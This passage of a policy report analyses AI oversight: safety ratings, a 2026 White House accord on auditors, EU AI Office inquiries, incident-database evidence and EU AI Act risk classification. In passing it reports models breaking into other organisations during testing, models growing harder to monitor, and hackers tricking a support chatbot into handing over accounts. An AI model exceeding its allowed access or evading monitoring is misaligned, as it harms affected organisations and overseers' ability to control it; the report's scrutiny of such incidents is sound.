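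The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety because it includes some test results, but many of its indicators concern policies and promises. A company that writes a good safety framework and ignores it will keep its grade until somebody finds out. In July 2026, both companies graded C+ disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing. This doesn't show that lower-graded companies are safer, because they may have failed to notice or report similar incidents. Ratings are most useful for showing which questions a company hasn't answered.

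### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

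The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They must also announce by then how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the same date.

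*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The published commitments don't specify how much the auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the findings. A company could apparently comply by hiring a firm for three weeks of API testing, which would be AAL-1 at best, or by giving it unrestricted access for years.

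The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without checking whether the rules are good enough. The accord would be much more useful if the task force set a common minimum for access and required a public summary by a fixed date. Even so, it commits six very large companies to outside auditors at least a year before Illinois, the only state to require them of frontier developers, starts doing so.

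### The Commission's questions

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on AI companies to volunteer information about their general-purpose models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Mythos. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to demand information and impose fines.

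Within weeks, the Commission used that power to send requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such a request comes before any formal investigation, but the Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, demand access to it and appoint independent experts to help.

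In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, explains that the office was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

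On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing protects the companies, but people familiar with the case suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

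Written answers can still be wrong. In November, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others told EU leaders in a letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, evaluation results and the like. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

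Outsiders could start with these two kinds of claim, because they can check both without first settling what "safe" means. The AI Office could compare a company's compute figure with its chip records and repeat a sample of its tests on the same version of the model. The main constraint is staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, roughly one for each company that received the first round of questions. The office will probably need to appoint outside experts for the most technical work, and should first check whether the company under examination is also a client of those experts.

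## Do the classes match where harm occurs, and do assessors agree on them?

An auditor can confirm that a company carries out the duties of its risk class, but those duties protect people only if the class is right. That depends on whether legislators put the dangerous uses in the strict classes and whether two competent assessors would put the same product in the same class.

### What 1,901 incidents show

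Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined 1,901 incidents in which AI contributed to harm and checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that kind of harm. Their results don't directly test any legal risk class, but they show which companies and harms appear in the public record.

The sample comes from three public databases, which together yielded 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. It includes only incidents involving a company that files reports with the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, and that had filings from both before and after the incident. The first condition removed 6,771 incidents and the second another 329. OpenAI is missing from the sample because it did not file with the SEC, although the full collection links it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

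To decide who was responsible, the researchers applied the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer to the news articles instead of using the databases' own labels. One database, for example, uses "deployers" for the hackers who tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and had to quote evidence for each label. A smaller Claude model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and a person checked 100.

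Cohen's kappa measures agreement between coders, and is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.92 between the main model and the human coder. Between the two models, it was 0.86 to 0.92 on who provided the system but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who deployed it, so the deployer seems harder to identify from news reports than the provider. Both models come from the same developer and may share mistakes, which makes the human check more important, but it covered only 100 incidents.

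The researchers counted upstream suppliers, such as the maker of a model inside another company's product, only in a separate test, which added 53 incidents. That number may understate how often suppliers are involved. The test could add only suppliers that file with the SEC, and a journalist writing about an unfair hiring tool may never learn whose model it uses.

Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. About 42% were system failures, in which AI made errors, worked unreliably or was compromised by an attack. Another 9% were harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of the system failures and 2% of the harms to society. They had warned investors about 58% of the incidents in which they only provided the system, and 24% of those in which they only deployed it. A regulator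 relying on companies' own risk reports would therefore learn least from companies that deploy AI.

The sample also underrepresents malicious use, such as fraud and deepfakes. Malicious use makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because nobody could name a responsible company for many of the scams.

The published results don't sort incidents by legal class. The table applies the EU's classes to five incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, as if each had happened in the EU under the current rules.

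| Incident | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die | Transparency duties for the chatbot, and probably systemic-risk duties for the model |
| Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80% | Minimal risk, though other EU law covers large search engines |
| A Tesla on Autopilot crashed into five police officers | Requirements mainly through vehicle safety law |
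| A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital | High-risk only if the robot met the tests for AI in products, with requirements mainly through machinery law |
| Five companies' speech recognition made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones | Minimal risk, unless a provider intended it for a listed use |

None of the five clearly belongs on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, but they are not a representative sample, and some of these harms fall under other laws that may suit them better. The figure for malicious use is stronger evidence of a mismatch. Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, and no honest provider intends its voice generator to be used for scams. Malicious use, the largest group of recorded incidents, therefore probably falls mostly outside the high-risk class.

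Someone could test this properly with the data the researchers released, which labels each use by sector. Several labels, such as employment and law enforcement, closely resemble the areas in Annex III, but the tester would still have to check each use against the wording of the list.

### Why incident counts aren't rates

An incident database counts harms that somebody noticed and reported. Unfair rejections by hiring tools leave nothing the public can see, so they are less likely to be counted than car crashes, which leave wrecks and police files. If journalists learned of half of all serious crashes involving driver assistance but only one in 10,000 unfair rejections, a database with 50 crashes and 5 unfair rejections would mean that 100 crashes and 50,000 unfair rejections had occurred.

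The databases also don't record how many times people used each system, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Two hundred incidents in a billion conversations is a much lower rate than two in a million job applications. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode as one incident, so one crash counts as much as a biased tool that rejects thousands of people over three years. The researchers also warn that the databases are skewed towards large, English-speaking companies and record allegations as well as established facts.

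Incidents are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but they can't show that hiring software is safer than driver assistance, or that a use with no recorded incidents belongs in a low class. Authorities could compare risks better once providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to them, but only if the authorities also collect figures on how many people each system affects.

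### Do assessors reach the same class?

In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* tested the draft criteria on company software. The 106 systems came from a library of AI uses built in a project with Germany's economics ministry, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The assessors classified 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. They could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, which are among the areas where a wrong classification matters most.

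A larger 2026 study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups. It could not classify 69 of them (11%) and put 25.4% of the other 559 in the high-risk class, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission had predicted in 2021. The unclear share fell from 40% to 11%, which is encouraging but hard to interpret because both the sample and the method had changed.

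The comparison with the Commission's prediction is also weaker than it looks, because the Commission predicted a share of applications, while the appliedAI Institute counted startups and gave each one the class of its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). Uses within one startup are not independent, but 25% of startups could still be consistent with a share of applications inside the Commission's range. The study also ignored the exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk, and applying them would lower the share further.

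Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two people then checked the result. The vote matched the final human label for 89.6% of the startups. It identified all 142 high-risk startups but also put 49 of the 270 low-risk ones in the high-risk class. The reviewers saw the models' answer first, which probably raised agreement, and the study doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed. The models are now old, so current ones may do better.

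*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automated classification on purpose-made scenarios. The system identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It was less reliable at distinguishing limited from minimal risk, which the Act defines less explicitly. Test scenarios tend to state the facts that determine the class, but a startup's website often omits them.

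The most direct evidence on whether people agree comes from a very small, recent study. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five AI ethics experts classified two open-source systems. All five called a CV-ranking tool high-risk. The other system outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell. The researchers had picked this system because a decisive fact about it was open to dispute, so the split shows how much experts can differ on a hard case but not how often they disagree. None of the five was a market surveillance official.

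Employees who classify their own company's software know more about it but less about the law. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (*Self-Service or Not?*, 2026) gave 78 employees of a large global company an online questionnaire based on the Act. The researchers watched 11 employees use it and let the other 67 work alone. Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether another EU product law required an outside assessment. Answering that question can take detailed knowledge of 20 laws.

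The observed employees also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". Some misclassified their systems because they considered how someone might misuse the software instead of what it was for. The researchers didn't measure how many final answers were correct.

Two other studies measured agreement on the Act, though not on risk classes. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each excerpt of technical documentation complied with the Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the researchers considered this too low for strong conclusions. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems by type. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The paper cautions that people with the same professional background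 can agree consistently and still misread the law.

Nobody appears to have asked several lawyers or national authorities to independently classify the same large set of real products under the final Act. The Commission could organise this cheaply before December 2027 by sending 100 anonymised product files to authorities in several countries. It could then see where its guidelines need another example by looking at the products on which the authorities disagreed.

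### What high-risk status costs

A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The appliedAI Institute, which quotes this estimate, warns that the cost is hard to predict and depends heavily on the type of conformity assessment. The estimate also predates the final Act and the 2026 concessions to smaller companies. A medical device maker that already runs a quality management system would presumably pay less than a software startup without one.

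Even so, one year of compliance would use roughly 9% to 22% of the money a typical company in the startup study had raised. Median funding was between about €1.4 million and €2.4 million in every risk class.

For the CV tool's vendor, with revenue of €2 million, the estimate is 11% to 16% of a year's revenue. Its maximum fine of €60,000 is less than a third of the lower estimate. On money alone, the vendor would do better to call its tool a narrow procedural aid and pay the fine if caught. It has more to fear from an order to withdraw the tool, or from customers who ask for proof of compliance. Authorities that want honest classification should therefore be quick to stop sales.

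Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". A provider can do it without lying, by choosing the definition of probability that suits it. If a tool ranks a million CVs a year and has a one in 100,000 chance of seriously wronging each applicant, its provider can report a risk of 0.001% per ranking, even though it should expect the tool to seriously wrong about ten people over the year.

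A provider can also benefit from collecting little data. If it tests 300 CVs and finds no serious errors, it might report a probability of zero, but the result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring providers to report estimates under several interpretations, which would make selective reporting harder.

Loose definitions leave providers more room to deliberately classify their systems too low. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) with developers, sellers and users, warns that the Act's broad definitions could introduce loopholes. Providers have a clear incentive to classify too low, but nobody appears to have measured how often they do so deliberately.

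### Can harms to rights be ranked?

Suppose one system wrongly rejects 1,000 job applicants and another causes the police to hold one innocent person overnight. Which is riskier depends on how bad a night in custody is compared with a wrongful rejection, and more data won't settle that. Gasiola and colleagues name Gellert, Yeung and Bygrave among the legal scholars who question whether anyone can measure harm to fundamental rights this way. The Commission accepted in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not express such harm in money.

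The ranking of systems also depends on the formula used. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. On an invented scale, a system with a 10% chance of causing a harm of severity 10 has an expected risk of 1. A second system with a 0.01% chance of causing a harm of severity 5,000 has an expected risk of only 0.5. A regulator that considers severity first would still start with the second system.

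Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act mostly puts severity first. For example, it restricts live biometric identification by the police regardless of how likely harm is in each case. They think measuring harm is compatible with protecting rights if assessors rank harms by severity instead of pricing them. Ranking is a reasonable way to compare similar cases, and courts do something like it when they weigh one right against another. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than the next, so assessors can't multiply it by a probability, and someone still has to decide where the high-risk class begins.

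Critics object that the language of risk hides who makes that decision and why. Isabel Kusche, who studies the Act using sociological risk research, concludes that framing every possible harm as a matter of fundamental rights makes a political classification of high-risk systems possible. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also trace the main difficulties to the kind of risk involved, since the Act must protect rights and social values as well as physical safety. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, find that the Commission disregarded evidence from its own public consultations on several important points, including whether to regulate AI across the whole economy or sector by sector.

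Ebers instead complains that the Act isn't risk-based enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) summarises his view that the categories are predefined and inflexible, and that most providers certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also calls the separate category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

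As critics argue, the tiers don't strictly measure risk. The EU's high-risk list includes software that prices life insurance but not software that prices car insurance, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk that could explain such choices. They still defend classification because legislators need some way to decide which AI systems get more attention, unless they want to impose the same duties on all of them.

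The same is true of enforcement. Suppose an authority can inspect 200 systems a year and 5,000 are on sale. If 5% of them are high-risk, it can inspect 80% of that class, but if 25% are, it can inspect only 16%. Without a legal list, its officials would still have to choose 200 systems, and the public might never learn how they chose.

People can at least challenge a published list. A consumer group can ask why car insurance is missing, and members of the European Parliament can object when the Commission tries to remove a use. Such challenges would be easier if the Commission published its reasons for listing each use and separated the evidence of harm from the judgement about how much that harm matters.
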